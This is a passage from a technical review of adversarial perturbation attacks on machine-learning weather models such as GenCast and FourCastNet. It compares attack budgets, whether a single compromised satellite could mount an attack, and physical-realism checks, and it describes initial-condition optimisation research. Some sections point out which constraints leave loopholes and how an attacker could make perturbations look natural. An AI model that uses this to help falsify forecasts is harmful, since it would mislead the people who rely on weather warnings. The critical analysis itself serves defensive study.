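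The published detection rates also suggest that the perturbations were closer to 0.071 σ_b than to 0.0025 σ_b. Imgrund and colleagues tested whether the variance of the perturbed analysis was too high. With 5.5 million independent values, the measured variance fluctuates by about 0.06% by chance. A perturbation of 0.0025 σ_b adds only 0.0006%, so the test would flag it no more often than it flags clean data. Yet the test caught 46% of the temperature perturbations from DP-Attacker, which on average stayed within the full budget. A perturbation of 0.071 σ_b adds 0.5% to the variance, enough to explain such a rate.

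The size of a perturbation scales with the square root of the noise increase, so the reported percentages make the smaller attacks look smaller than they are. Between the full budget and the smallest one, the noise increase falls by a factor of 12.5, but the perturbation shrinks by a factor of only 3.5.

The size in kelvins depends on σ_b, which Imgrund and colleagues estimated from GenCast's one-step forecasts, averaging the variance over all grid points and forecasts. Two features of this method probably make the estimate somewhat large:

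- Each GenCast forecast contains its own random draw. In a well-calibrated ensemble, a single member differs from the analysis by about √2 times as much as the ensemble mean does. If Imgrund and colleagues used one member per forecast, their σ_b is about 40% larger than the error of the ensemble mean.
- Half the rows of a latitude-longitude grid lie poleward of 45 degrees, an area that covers only 29% of the Earth. A plain average over grid points gives these regions too much weight, and some of them have few observations and large errors.

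With a background error of 1 K, the full budget allows a typical temperature change of 0.07 K. Even with a background error of 2 K, the change would be only 0.14 K.

The rerun by Ueyama and colleagues may have used a much larger perturbation. They do not explain how they normalised their units. If they divided temperature by its standard deviation in the training data, as the network's own scaling does, 0.07 units would be about 1.5 K, roughly 20 times the original size. The removal of 95% of the forecast rain would then be weaker evidence of what very small perturbations can do.

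### The studies on one scale

In the table below, only the second column comes from the studies. The other columns are conversions that use the standard deviations and the 1 K, 1 m/s and 5 m errors assumed above. The rows for random noise are there for comparison.

| Perturbation | Size as stated | Normalised units | Two-metre temperature | Wind component | 500 hPa height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
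| Imgrund and colleagues, full budget | 0.25% more noise | 0.001 to 0.014 | 0.07 K | 0.07 m/s | 0.35 m |
| Zhang and colleagues, each step | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 K | 0.25 m/s | 17 m |
| Lizerbram and colleagues, random noise that left Florence's track intact | 10% | 0.1 | 2 K | 0.5 m/s | 34 m |
| *FourCastNet*, random noise for ensembles | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 K | 1.5 m/s | 100 m |
| Arif and colleagues, South America | 0.105 of the noise's length | 0.59 | 12 K | unchanged | unchanged |
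| Arif and colleagues, temperature everywhere | 0.565 of the noise's length | 0.76 | 16 K | unchanged | unchanged |
| *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, random noise | 1 standard deviation | 1 | 21 K | 5 m/s | 340 m |
| Deng and colleagues, FABLE, global test | at most 2.5 standard deviations | up to 2.5 | up to 53 K | not an input | not an input |
| Deng and colleagues, Cyc-Attack | at most 3 standard deviations | up to 3 | up to 63 K | up to 15 m/s | up to 1,000 m |

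The rows show typical sizes, except the last two, which show the largest change allowed to any single value. These limits hardly restrict the attacker, and FABLE's actual changes were far smaller. The conversion for Cyc-Attack assumes that its standard deviations are those of the training data.

Among the attacks whose typical perturbation size is known, only the one on GenCast uses perturbations clearly smaller than the assumed analysis error in every variable. The South American perturbation by Arif and colleagues changes the temperature at each affected point by about 12 times the assumed temperature error.

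Random noise is a poor standard for judging whether a perturbation is small, though Arif and colleagues use it. Researchers often choose noise to stress a model or to get a useful ensemble, rather than to imitate analysis error. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, for example, includes tests of four models with noise of ten standard deviations. For two-metre temperature, that noise is typically about 210 K, which would put many grid points below absolute zero.

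### "0.1% of the measurements"

Imgrund and colleagues found that their attack needed to increase the noise by about 0.08% on average for extreme wind or heat. But their abstract presents this percentage as a share of the data, stating that the attack changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements".

The algorithm does not limit how many values it changes. Neither the gradient updates nor the projection sets most changes to zero, so nearly every value changes at least slightly. Ueyama and colleagues compared how widely the perturbations spread by counting the grid points that changed by less than 0.01. The original attack left fewer such points than their method did at any setting.

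An attack that changed only 0.1% of the values would alter about 5,500 of the 5.5 million in each state. To keep the same root-mean-square size over the whole grid, each change would have to be √1,000, or about 32, times as large. At the level that produced extreme wind or heat, the typical change would rise from 0.04 to about 1.3 background standard deviations. Individual readings would then stand out much more, and the attacker would lose the advantage of combining millions of tiny changes.

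Imgrund and colleagues also describe a weaker attacker than the one they test. They assume that someone who controls one satellite can modify only a small fraction of the values at each grid point, but their experiment lets the attacker modify all 84 values at every point, in both input states.

### A global limit allows large local changes

The GenCast budget limits each variable's standard deviation over the whole globe, so it does not stop the attacker from making a large change in one region. Suppose a perturbation has the same size a at k grid points and is zero everywhere else. Ignoring the tiny correction needed to give it a mean of zero, its standard deviation over the grid is

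a √(k / 65,160).

If the perturbation is confined to k grid points, the local change can therefore be √(65,160 / k) times the budget, or about 25 times for k = 100. On the one-degree grid, 100 points form a box of ten by ten degrees, about 1,100 km across at the equator. With the full budget and a background error of 1 K, the attacker could change the temperature by 1.8 K throughout that box. The same budget would allow a change of 0.6 K across 1,000 points or 18 K at a single point.

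Imgrund and colleagues describe an attacker whose perturbation stays below the expected variability at the grid points it affects, but the projection in their algorithm enforces this limit only on average over the globe. They also average the background error over the globe, which makes the limit too loose where forecasts are good. If the local background error is half the global average, a change of 1.8 K in the ten-degree box is 3.6 times the local error instead of 1.8 times.

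A gradient-based search can change the forecast more by concentrating the budget where the forecast is most sensitive. For a two-day forecast of the wind over a city, much of that sensitivity probably lies within a few thousand kilometres, in the region from which weather systems can arrive in that time. The published results do not include the largest local change, so they do not show how much the attack on GenCast concentrated its budget.

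The other studies' limits differ in how far they allow a perturbation to be concentrated. Zhang and colleagues changed every value by the same amount in normalised units, so the perturbation could not be concentrated in a few places. Arif and colleagues measure the perturbation as a single length across all variables, which does not show whether it is concentrated in one variable or region. An attack on GenCast has a separate budget for each variable and cannot shift any of it to another.

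Limiting the perturbation at each grid point, based on the analysis error at that place and time, would close most of these loopholes. It would also make the attack harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Could one satellite do it?

Imgrund and colleagues justify their perturbation budget by comparing it with the influence of a single satellite. About 100 meteorological satellites contribute data to ECMWF, so they reason that an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. Because observation error is typically larger than background error, they use the background error as a lower bound and limit the noise increase to 0.25% of it, which they call conservative. In their talk slides, they conclude that one satellite is enough to control the forecast.

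The arithmetic is consistent if the 1% refers to variance. A perturbation of 0.071 σ_b adds 0.5% to the variance, which is half the share assumed for one satellite. The weak point is the comparison between observation error and background error. A single reading often has a larger error than the background, but when many readings of the same quantity are combined, their errors partly cancel, and the combined error can be much smaller than the background's.

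Suppose 100 satellites measure the temperature at one place, and their errors and the background's are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 K. The best analysis is the average of these 101 values, so each satellite has a weight of 1/101. To move the analysis by 0.07 K, one compromised satellite would have to misreport the temperature by about 7 K. Imgrund and colleagues note that weather centres check whether an observation lies within a reasonable range of the best estimate, and an error of seven standard deviations would probably fail such a check.

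The result depends on how many satellites observe the same thing. With ten satellites instead of 100, the false reading has to be off by only 0.8 K, which is within its normal error. Real satellites differ in their orbits and instruments, and no single number describes their overlap. One satellite might have enough influence over a remote ocean but far too little over a region that many instruments cover.

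An attacker who controlled several satellites could make smaller changes to the data from each. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 contributing satellites run by US agencies and the US Navy, 14 by European organisations and three by Chinese ones. Assuming 100 equal satellites, the error needed per satellite would be about 0.15 K for the US group, 0.5 K for the European group and 2.4 K for the Chinese group. By this estimate, the operator of a large fleet is a more plausible attacker than someone who has taken over a single satellite.

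The attack needs a specific pattern across 5.5 million values in each of two states, so influence over the average size of the error is also not enough. Based on Isaksen's 2013 count, an average satellite among 100 would supply at most about 120,000 observations per 12 hours. If each observation let the attacker control one independent pattern, the attacker would have about one pattern for every 46 values in each state.

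In the linear approximation, restricting a perturbation of fixed size to that many randomly chosen patterns divides its effect by √46, or nearly seven. The average temperature shift at the full budget would drop from 24.6 K to less than 4 K. This estimate is crude because the patterns a satellite can influence are not random and modern instruments deliver far more data. Assimilation also spreads each observation over a wide area, and the forecast may be more sensitive to broad patterns than to random ones.

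The one-satellite budget is therefore an assumption about how much error an attacker could add. To test it, researchers would have to alter the data from one real satellite, rerun the assimilation and measure how the analysis changes.

### The forecast shift compared with ensemble spread

The resulting forecast changes are large. At the full budget, the attack on GenCast changed the forecast temperature by 24.6 K and the wind by 30.7 m/s. If we assume, again as round values, that an ordinary two-day forecast has an ensemble spread of 2 K for temperature and 2 m/s for wind, these changes are about 12 and 15 times the spread.

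The exact spread of the ordinary forecast makes little difference here, because these shifts would fall within two standard deviations only if the spread were more than 12 K for temperature and 15 m/s for wind. A two-day forecast with that much spread would be almost useless.

Precipitation needs a different measure, because most ensemble members often predict little or no rain while a few predict a great deal. Ueyama and colleagues used Imgrund and colleagues' definition of extreme rain and calculated a threshold of about 67 mm above normal in 12 hours. The average shift of 221 mm is more than three times that threshold.

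Spread also depends partly on how the ensemble is designed. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) compares four ways of perturbing the initial conditions of FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO, the network behind the second version of FourCastNet. Two use random noise, and two use bred vectors, which are differences between forecasts that have already grown in the model. Each method has a scaling factor that controls the size of the perturbation, and the researchers chose its value by testing its effect on the ensemble's spread, error and overall quality. A fair comparison therefore needs the spread of the same model, initialized the way its users initialize it.

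The assumed spread also gives a rough estimate of the attacker's advantage. If ordinary full-size errors in the initial condition lead to a spread of 2 K after two days, errors 0.071 times as large lead to about 0.14 K in the linear approximation. The attack's shift of 24.6 K is about 170 times that, and the corresponding factor for wind is about 220. GenCast's own random draws cause part of the spread, so the true factors are probably higher.

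These values are well below the theoretical limit of √n, which is about 3,300 for the 11 million values in the two input states and usually lower for correlated errors. If the perturbation had been only 0.0025 σ_b, the factors would have been about 4,900 and 6,100, above the limit, which is further reason to think the full budget was 0.07.

The attack on GenCast turned a typical temperature change of about 0.07 K into a shift of almost 25 K at the target. The attack on FourCastNet by Arif and colleagues shows no comparable amplification. They changed the current two-metre temperature by a typical 16 K to make tomorrow's forecast resemble the weather four days later at the same hour. Temperatures over most of the globe change by much less than 16 K in four days, so the attack probably changed the forecast by less than it changed the initial condition.

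## Physical plausibility and spatial scale

A perturbation that is small in every variable can still turn the analysis into a state that never occurs in the real atmosphere. In a real state, each value lies within a natural range, variables such as wind and pressure are physically consistent with each other, and variation decreases toward small scales at a characteristic rate. Published attacks limit the values, and some also limit roughness, but none of those described so far forces the variables to be consistent with each other.

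### Range, balance and scale

A range check catches negative humidity or a surface temperature of 80 °C, but a single limit for the whole globe is very loose. A temperature of 40 °C is ordinary in the Sahara in July and impossible at the South Pole, so a useful range has to depend on place and season.

Balance concerns the relation between variables. In the mid-latitudes, above the lowest kilometre or so, the force from horizontal pressure differences nearly cancels the Coriolis force, an effect of the Earth's rotation. The wind therefore blows along lines of equal pressure, at a speed close to

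V = (1 / ρf) × Δp / Δn,

where Δp / Δn is the pressure change per metre across the wind, ρ is the air density and f is the Coriolis parameter, about 0.0001 per second at 45 degrees latitude. If the pressure falls by 10 hPa over 1,000 km and the density is 1.2 kg/m³, the balanced wind is about 8 m/s.

If a perturbation's pressure change builds up to 1 hPa over 1,000 km, the wind has to change by only 0.8 m/s to stay in balance. If the same change occurs between two neighbouring points on a one-degree grid, 111 km apart, the wind has to change by more than 7 m/s. The real atmosphere and physics-based models both remove an imbalance within hours by emitting gravity waves. The formula is less accurate near the ground and in tightly curved flow such as a hurricane, and it fails at the equator, where f is zero.

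The attack on GenCast sets separate budgets for each variable, allowing typical changes of about 0.35 m in the height of the 500 hPa surface and 0.07 m/s in the wind. At 45 degrees latitude, waves with these amplitudes are in geostrophic balance only at a wavelength of about 3,000 km. At 400 km, a wind change of 0.07 m/s would balance a height change of only 0.05 m. A fine-scale perturbation that uses the full budget for both variables therefore cannot be in balance.

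The power spectrum shows how much of a field's variation occurs at each spatial scale. To compute it, one writes the field as a sum of waves and adds up the squared amplitudes, or energy, at each wavelength. For wind at the height of the jet stream, at wavelengths of a few thousand kilometres, halving the wavelength leaves about an eighth of the energy. Below several hundred kilometres, it leaves about a third. Random noise drawn independently at each grid point shows no such decline. On a one-degree grid, roughly 70% of its variance lies at wavelengths below 400 km, compared with about 1% for a real wind field.

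A field can also have too little fine-scale variation. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) compares two learned models that started from smoothed fields. In ERA5, the fine-scale share of the variation was 0.0021. In one model, this share levelled off at about 0.0005 after six days. In the other, which was trained with a constraint on its internal representation, the share rose for 14 days and then stayed near the ERA5 value.

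An atmospheric state can pass one of these tests and fail another. Combining the pressure field of one January day with the winds of another, for example, gives a state in which every value is within range and every spectrum is natural, but the winds blow around highs and lows that are not in the pressure field.

### WAAPO's penalties

To discourage roughness, Arif and colleagues' attack on FourCastNet, WAAPO, penalises the total variation of the perturbation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring grid points. This penalty discourages noise but not sharp edges. Temperature perturbations of 0, 4, 8 and 12 K at four neighbouring points have a total variation of 12, and so do perturbations of 0, 0, 12 and 12 K, despite the abrupt jump. Repeated ups and downs raise the total, so perturbations of 0, 12, 0 and 12 K give 36.

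The total-variation penalty also allows large changes, because it applies only above a threshold for the whole field. For two-metre temperature, the threshold appears to be about 27,900 in normalised units, if the list of thresholds follows the paper's order of variables. A uniform change of 0.59 units over South America, the size calculated earlier, adds at most about 590 to the total variation, or 2% of the threshold, even with a sharp edge all the way round. Independent noise of the same size over the same area would alone reach about 80,000. The penalty did have some effect, since in the maps Arif and colleagues show, it replaced a clearly visible patch with a more diffuse one.

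The limits on extreme values are harder to interpret. According to the description, each limit is the variable's largest value in a five-day forecast, but 19 of the 20 listed limits are below 0.00001. Limits that low would penalise practically every field at every step, even those without unusual values.

WAAPO has no term for physical balance, and changing only the two-metre temperature tends to upset it. Arif and colleagues consider it an advantage that wind and pressure stay unchanged, because a meteorologist would have fewer discrepancies to notice. But air expands as it warms, so a temperature change should also alter the heights of the pressure surfaces. Suppose a warming of 12 K at the ground fades steadily to zero at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. The layer between 1000 and 850 hPa would then have to thicken by almost 30 m. FourCastNet takes the heights of both levels as input, and WAAPO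 leaves them unchanged. A warming confined to the lowest hundred metres would require a much smaller adjustment, so the altered state is not strictly impossible, but 12 K of warming in such a shallow layer over most of a continent would be very odd.

### FABLE's wavelet bands

FABLE, the localised attack by Deng and colleagues, controls spatial scale more directly. It uses a Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each pair of neighbouring values a and b with

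(a + b) / √2 and (a − b) / √2.

Taking the sum and difference of neighboring values separates the broad pattern from the detail. Doing this along time, latitude and longitude splits the input into eight bands. The penalty on changes is weighted 0.8 for bands with detail in one dimension, 0.5 for detail in two and 0.2 for detail in all three, so the search is penalized least for changing the finest band.

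Deng and colleagues do not make clear how they treat the broadest band, which has no detail in any dimension. They write in one place that they leave it out of the penalty, which would let the attack change the broad pattern freely. In another place they write that they leave it out of the perturbation, in which case the attack could not change that pattern at all.

What counts as "fine" also depends on the grid. In the global test, grid points are 5.625 degrees apart, or about 625 km at the equator, so the shortest wave the grid can represent is about 1,250 km long, the size of a substantial weather system.

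Deng and colleagues judge realism by spatial and temporal autocorrelation. They measure spatial autocorrelation with Moran's I, which is higher when nearby places on a map have similar values and close to zero for noise. Temporal autocorrelation measures how closely the series of values at one place resembles itself some steps later. They report the average difference in each measure between the original and perturbed inputs, so lower numbers are better.

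Neither measure tests the balance between winds and pressure, because each uses a single variable. The attacked models also had only one variable each, so this balance could not be checked. Deng and colleagues describe physical consistency across variables as a key challenge for future work. Moran's I is also a weak test of the spectrum, because it reduces all spatial scales to one number, so fields with quite different spectra can have the same value.

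Even by these measures, the wavelet bands bring no clear gain in spatial realism over Adam applied directly to the grid values:

| Temperature test | FABLE | Adam on grid values | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: size of the change | 0.0087 | 0.0207 | 0.1709 |
| Global: spatial difference | 0.0018 | 0.0019 | 0.0435 |
| Global: temporal difference | 0.029 | 0.074 | 0.225 |
| North America: size of the change | 0.0140 | 0.0149 | 0.0622 |
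| North America: spatial difference | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.121 |
| North America: temporal difference | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.154 |

In the global test, FABLE disturbed the temporal pattern 39% as much as Adam did, probably mostly because its changes were only 42% as large. In North America, where the two attacks made changes of nearly equal size, FABLE disturbed the temporal pattern slightly less than Adam did and the spatial pattern more.

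The strength of the penalty mattered more. In another test on North American temperature, Deng and colleagues made it 100 times stronger than their standard setting. The spatial difference fell from 0.064 to 0.0013, while the error inside the target area rose only from 0.39 to 0.57 standard deviations. A further tenfold increase in the penalty raised that error to 2.05. Up to a point, an attacker can thus make the input look much more natural by these measures while adding little error inside the target area.

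Deng and colleagues also varied the weights of the bands. The setting that most favoured the finest-scale changes kept the input closest to the original, which made the changes easier to hide, but it reached the target less well.

### Why optimised initial conditions contain fine-scale noise

Vonich and Hakim encountered a related problem when they optimised GraphCast's initial conditions to make its forecasts more accurate. As they explain in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, the loss depends on the initial condition only through the states that follow. If the model damps fine-scale noise in its first step, the noise barely changes the loss, so the optimisation does little to remove it. The same applies to an attack, because its target loss also depends only on the forecast.

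The optimiser probably adds some of the noise. Suppose a model retains 90% of a broad change after one step but only 1% of a fine-scale one. If both would otherwise affect the loss equally, the gradient for the fine-scale change is 90 times smaller, and plain gradient descent would make that change 90 times smaller too. The sign method uses only the gradient's sign, so it changes both by the same amount. Adam does nearly the same when the gradient keeps its sign between iterations.

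To suppress the noise, Vonich and Hakim penalised the squared Laplacian of the change. At each grid point, the Laplacian is the sum of the changes at the four neighbouring points minus four times the change at the point itself. It is close to zero where the change varies smoothly. For waves much longer than the grid spacing, halving the wavelength at the same amplitude makes the penalty about 16 times larger. Unlike WAAPO's total variation, this penalty applies to the change alone and has no threshold, so it acts on noise even where the weather is naturally rough. However, it treats each variable separately and does not enforce balance between variables. Vonich and Hakim used the one-degree version of GraphCast, which does not resolve the mesoscale (features a few kilometres to a few hundred kilometres across, such as thunderstorm clusters), so they limit their conclusions to larger weather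 patterns.

There is good evidence that learned weather models generally remove noise from their inputs, though some do so faster than others. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, which Vonich and Hakim cite, Lehmann and colleagues added noise of one standard deviation to the inputs of several models. The difference between the noisy and clean forecasts typically shrank at first, as the models removed part of the noise, then grew again within about ten days. Aurora needed about 50 six-hour steps to turn smoother, large-scale noise into realistic fields.

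GraphCast, the model Vonich and Hakim used, was among the weakest denoisers in that test. Its error began to grow exponentially early on, and it never produced realistic weather when started from pure noise. GraphCast predicts the change from one state to the next and adds it to the input, so noise persists unless the network predicts its removal. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this design may contribute to the instability of GraphCast and AIFS. In their retraining tests, however, a small version of Aurora became unstable when trained to predict changes, while a small SFNO became more accurate. Lehmann and colleagues also used noise far larger than the corrections Vonich and Hakim were optimising, and ran GraphCast on a finer grid. GraphCast may well damp small disturbances in its first step and fail on large ones, but neither paper tests this directly.

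Damping can also make a model's forecasts look more certain than they should. *HealDA* (2026), which introduces a learned data assimilation system, distinguishes learned models that slow error growth by being more accurate from those that slow it by artificially reducing variance.

Real analyses are also least certain at fine scales. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble already differ as much as they ever will at a wavelength of 400 km when the forecast starts, while their differences at 4,000 km can still grow a lot. A modest fine-scale perturbation would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary analysis error, but it would have little effect on the forecast if the model damps it. Broad perturbations survive the first step and keep growing, but they have to be smaller to stay within the analysis error because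 the analysis is more accurate at those scales.

### Plausible inputs and plausible forecasts

A learned model can turn other unrealistic inputs besides random numbers into weather. Lehmann and colleagues replaced Aurora's surface and atmospheric inputs with a picture of a cat, leaving fixed fields such as the land-sea mask intact. Within about 50 steps, the model was producing realistic weather.

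When Froelich and Engelke attacked GraphCast's cyclone tracks, the resulting forecasts were unrealistic, with implausible gradients and extra blurring. They attribute GraphCast's ordinary blurring to training losses that give little weight to small features. A squared-error loss penalises a sharp but slightly misplaced storm twice, once where the storm should have been and once where it was forecast, so a smoother forecast scores better. Subich, Husain and colleagues changed the loss to avoid this double penalty in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025).

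The attacks also blurred the forecasts of Froelich and Engelke's version of GraphCast, even though it was trained to produce sharper ones. The abstract gives no measure of how realistic the perturbed initial conditions were. Froelich and Engelke then turned to research on neural networks' preference for large-scale patterns, hoping to produce sharper cyclones, but they do not report whether this worked.

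Forecasts can fail these tests without an attack. In *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, Kim and Yoon compared GenCast forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for a single year, 2021, using the energy spectrum of the wind at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream. GenCast performed well at the scale of highs, lows and typhoons, but below about 400 km its spectrum flattened like that of random noise. Energy at the smallest scales rose as the GenCast forecasts went on, whereas it declined in the physics-based forecasts.

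A second test in effect checks whether the winds are balanced. Kim and Yoon split the wind into a rotating part and a part that spreads out or converges. A balanced mid-latitude wind circles around highs and lows, so it belongs almost entirely to the rotating part. In GenCast's mesoscale winds, the two parts were equally strong, as they are in random noise. Maps of the forecasts showed a grainy texture in place of the jet stream's sharp edges.

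Kim suspects that noise from GenCast's diffusion process remains in the finished forecast. The team found the same flat spectrum in four versions of GenCast and in the ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS. AIFS adds its noise inside the network instead of starting from a noisy field, so the cause may be the use of random noise in general rather than diffusion.

Deterministic models can have similar faults. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) examines Bris, whose grid is finer over one region than elsewhere. Its 500 hPa height field had erratic small-scale variations that were absent from both the analysis and the physics-based forecast, and they grew with lead time and altitude. The same forecasts were also too smooth at larger scales, so a forecast's spectrum can have too little energy at some wavelengths and too much at others.

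Noise or poor balance in a forecast is weak evidence of tampering. A fair test has to compare the suspect forecast with unperturbed forecasts from the same model, at the same lead time and on the same hardware, because rounding errors can look like the effect of a perturbation. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Pangu-Weather forecasts from identical initial conditions stayed identical, but lower-precision arithmetic made small differences grow noticeably more.

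### Sensitivity maps with recognisable weather patterns

An effective perturbation does not have to look like noise. In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) mapped how sensitive the forecast errors of their learned model, ConvCastNet, were to each part of the initial condition. They computed the gradient of the absolute forecast error, which is the same as the gradient of the forecast itself apart from its sign. The maps therefore also show where a small change would most change the forecast.

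One forecast started on 23 September 2022, when Hurricane Ian was forming in the Caribbean. For errors up to eight days ahead, the sensitivity to the west-east wind was mostly in the middle troposphere over the Caribbean. At 10 and 12 days, it spread upstream to the Pacific, Asia and Europe. Shifting the jet stream slightly southward, with stronger westerly winds south of the Caribbean islands and weaker ones to the north, would have reduced the error. Hurricane Fiona, which was downstream, had little influence. Sea surface temperature mattered much more than the temperature of land or ice.

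These findings fit what meteorologists know about how disturbances travel. They suggest that a learned model can be highly sensitive to broad, physically meaningful patterns, which an attacker could use without adding conspicuous noise. But Perkan and colleagues mention an earlier network, studied by Rasp and Thuerey, whose temperature forecasts depended on regions implausibly far away.

ConvCastNet's three-degree grid cannot represent waves shorter than about 670 km at the equator, so its smooth sensitivity maps do not show whether a finer model would respond to fine-scale noise. Perkan and colleagues computed gradients but did not add perturbations of any set size. The maps therefore show where the model is sensitive but do not measure how far an attack could push the forecast.

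### Limiting a perturbation to natural error patterns

A gradient also gives the sensitivity to wind and to pressure separately, and following it does not keep the two in balance. Data assimilation offers a remedy. Weather centres estimate how errors in the background vary together, for instance how an error in pressure usually comes with an error in wind and with similar errors nearby. A covariance matrix C can hold these relations for the analysis errors. An attacker who wanted a natural-looking perturbation could replace the separate budgets with a single limit,

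δᵀC⁻¹δ ≤ r²,

which makes unusual combinations of changes expensive. If g is the gradient of the forecast quantity J, the best perturbation in the linear approximation is

δ = r Cg / s, with s = √(gᵀCg).

Multiplying g by C spreads each change to neighbouring points and related variables, which makes the perturbation smoother and better balanced. The quantity s is the standard deviation of J that natural analysis errors would cause, and the attack shifts J by exactly r times s.

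None of the attacks described so far uses this limit, which would restrict them considerably. The average temperature shift in the GenCast attack is about 12 times the ensemble spread of 2 K assumed earlier, and natural errors would practically never produce a shift that large. With r = 3, the largest shift would be about 6 K, which would still be enough to turn a forecast of 32 °C into one of 38 °C. This estimate relies on the linear approximation and on an accurate C, which no weather centre has.

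## Optimising initial conditions for research, and what it implies for manipulation

Meteorologists optimise a model's initial conditions in the same way as an attacker, but for different reasons. They can make a forecast more accurate by using the weather that actually followed as the target. They can also use a loss that rewards heat to explore how much worse a heat wave could have been, or one that penalises rain to identify where an intervention in the real atmosphere might help.

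The success of these studies can make manipulation look easy, but that conclusion depends on several further premises, and not all of them hold.

### Making forecasts more accurate

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim searched for initial conditions from which GraphCast would have forecast the weather correctly. They used the one-degree version and started two forecasts on every day of 2020, 732 in all. GraphCast's training data ended in 2015, so it included none of this weather.

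Their loss was the one GraphCast's developers had used for training, a weighted mean squared error against ERA5:

L(δ) = (1/N) Σₖ ‖F_k(x₀ + δ) − r_k‖²,

where F_k is the forecast after k six-hour steps, r_k is the ERA5 state at that time and N is the number of steps. This has the form of a targeted attack, except that the target is the true weather and the forecast has to match it at every step.

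The search could change about 10.8 million values in the two input states, with no limit or penalty on the size of the changes. Vonich and Hakim only reset negative humidity and precipitation to zero. Gradients become hard to follow in long forecasts, so they first fitted two days, then extended the period by three days at a time, starting each search from the previous result. They fitted up to 14 days for all the forecasts and up to 32 days for 61 of them.

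The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The typical error therefore fell by about 63%. In the 61 longer cases, a 15-day forecast was on average about as accurate as an ordinary five-day forecast.

Vonich and Hakim measured how long the forecasts stayed useful by correlating forecast departures from normal weather with the actual ones. For 500 hPa height, the correlation stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for practical skill, until day 27.5, and it remained statistically significant until day 33. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they later questioned whether this result partly reflects overfitting, and the same changes to the initial conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%.

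At a typical grid point, the changes had a standard deviation of 5.0 m for the 500 hPa height and 0.33 K for the 850 hPa temperature. Vonich and Hakim say this is on the order of typical analysis error. One of their sources, *Estimation of analysis and forecast error variances* (Peña and Toth, 2014), estimated the errors of four centres' analyses north of 30°N in autumn 2008. For the 500 hPa height, its variances correspond to typical errors of 3.4 m at ECMWF, 5.4 m at the Canadian centre, 6.2 m at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction and 7.0 m at the US Navy's centre.

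The 5.0 m changes are therefore within the range of the four centres but about 1.5 times ECMWF's error. ERA5's error in 2020 was probably even smaller, because the observations and ECMWF's assimilation system had improved since 2008. The changes are also about 14 times the 0.35 m estimated earlier for the full budget of the GenCast attack.

On average, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other research suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5, so part of the change may correct a real error. But when Vonich and Hakim added the average change to every initial condition, the error fell by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to each start time.

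Vonich and Hakim considered whether their optimisation was an adversarial attack. They argue that an attack maximises a loss, whereas they minimised one. This distinguishes their method from untargeted attacks but not from targeted ones, which also minimise a loss. A better argument is that two input states had to reproduce 56 later ones, which leaves much less room for adversarial solutions than a target of one number. They also point to the coherent average pattern, but it accounts for very little of the improvement.

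### Making an extreme event more extreme

In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2025) looked for a worse version of the heat wave that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021, when the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C and beat the national record by 4.6 °C. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an event could have unfolded. Planners use storylines to prepare for extremes that have not yet happened.

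The study used the hybrid model NeuralGCM on a coarse 2.8-degree grid. The forecast started from ERA5 data for 21 June, eight days before the peak, and ran for 11 days. The loss was

L(δ) = β T_ref / T̄ + Σᵢ λᵢ (δᵢ / sᵢ)².

Here T̄ is the average temperature at 1000 hPa, near the ground, over the target region and the last five days. T_ref is a fixed reference temperature, δᵢ is the change to variable i, and sᵢ is a reference size for that variable. The first term falls as the forecast gets hotter, and the second rises with the size of the change. The weights β and λᵢ set the balance between them, so a large change is acceptable if it warms the forecast enough.

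After 75 steps of the search, the temperature peaked at 38.9 °C. The heat wave was up to 3.7 °C hotter than in the most extreme of 75 ordinary ensemble members. The search had strengthened the high-pressure system over the region and the planetary-scale waves around it, which is how severe heat waves develop in reality. A rerun on a 1.4-degree grid also produced more heat than any ensemble member.

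The 3.7 °C increase is relative to the model's own forecasts, not the observed temperatures. NeuralGCM's ordinary forecast from eight days ahead fell about 6 °C short of the real peak, so the result does not show that the actual heat wave could have been 3.7 °C hotter. Whittaker and Di Luca recommend testing the changes in a conventional weather model, which they had not done.

In the 75-step run, the largest local changes to the initial conditions were 5.0 K for temperature and 5.6 m/s for the west-east wind. The temperature change is several times the typical error of 1 K assumed earlier. Whittaker and Di Luca compare these changes with the largest departures among the ensemble members, 7.6 K and 12.7 m/s, but that ensemble gets its spread from random changes inside the learned part of the model, not from estimates of analysis error. They report only the largest changes, so it is unclear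 how widespread changes of this size were.

*Gray Swan Factory* (2026) describes a similar search that turns ordinary cyclones into storms like Hurricane Sandy of 2012. It also uses NeuralGCM and ERA5 initial conditions, and its loss targets the height of the 1000 hPa surface at the grid point nearest to Sandy's landfall. The loss also penalises rapid changes in the first hour of the forecast, which favours balanced initial states, and an attacker could easily add the same penalty.

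The method examines only initial conditions close to the original one, which *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) identifies as a drawback for research. Quite different conditions might lead to the same extreme. The limitation hardly matters to an attacker, who has to stay close to the original to avoid detection.

### Looking for physical interventions

Some researchers hope to weaken dangerous storms by changing the atmosphere. They could search over initial conditions to find which changes would have the most effect, but they would still need a way to make those changes.

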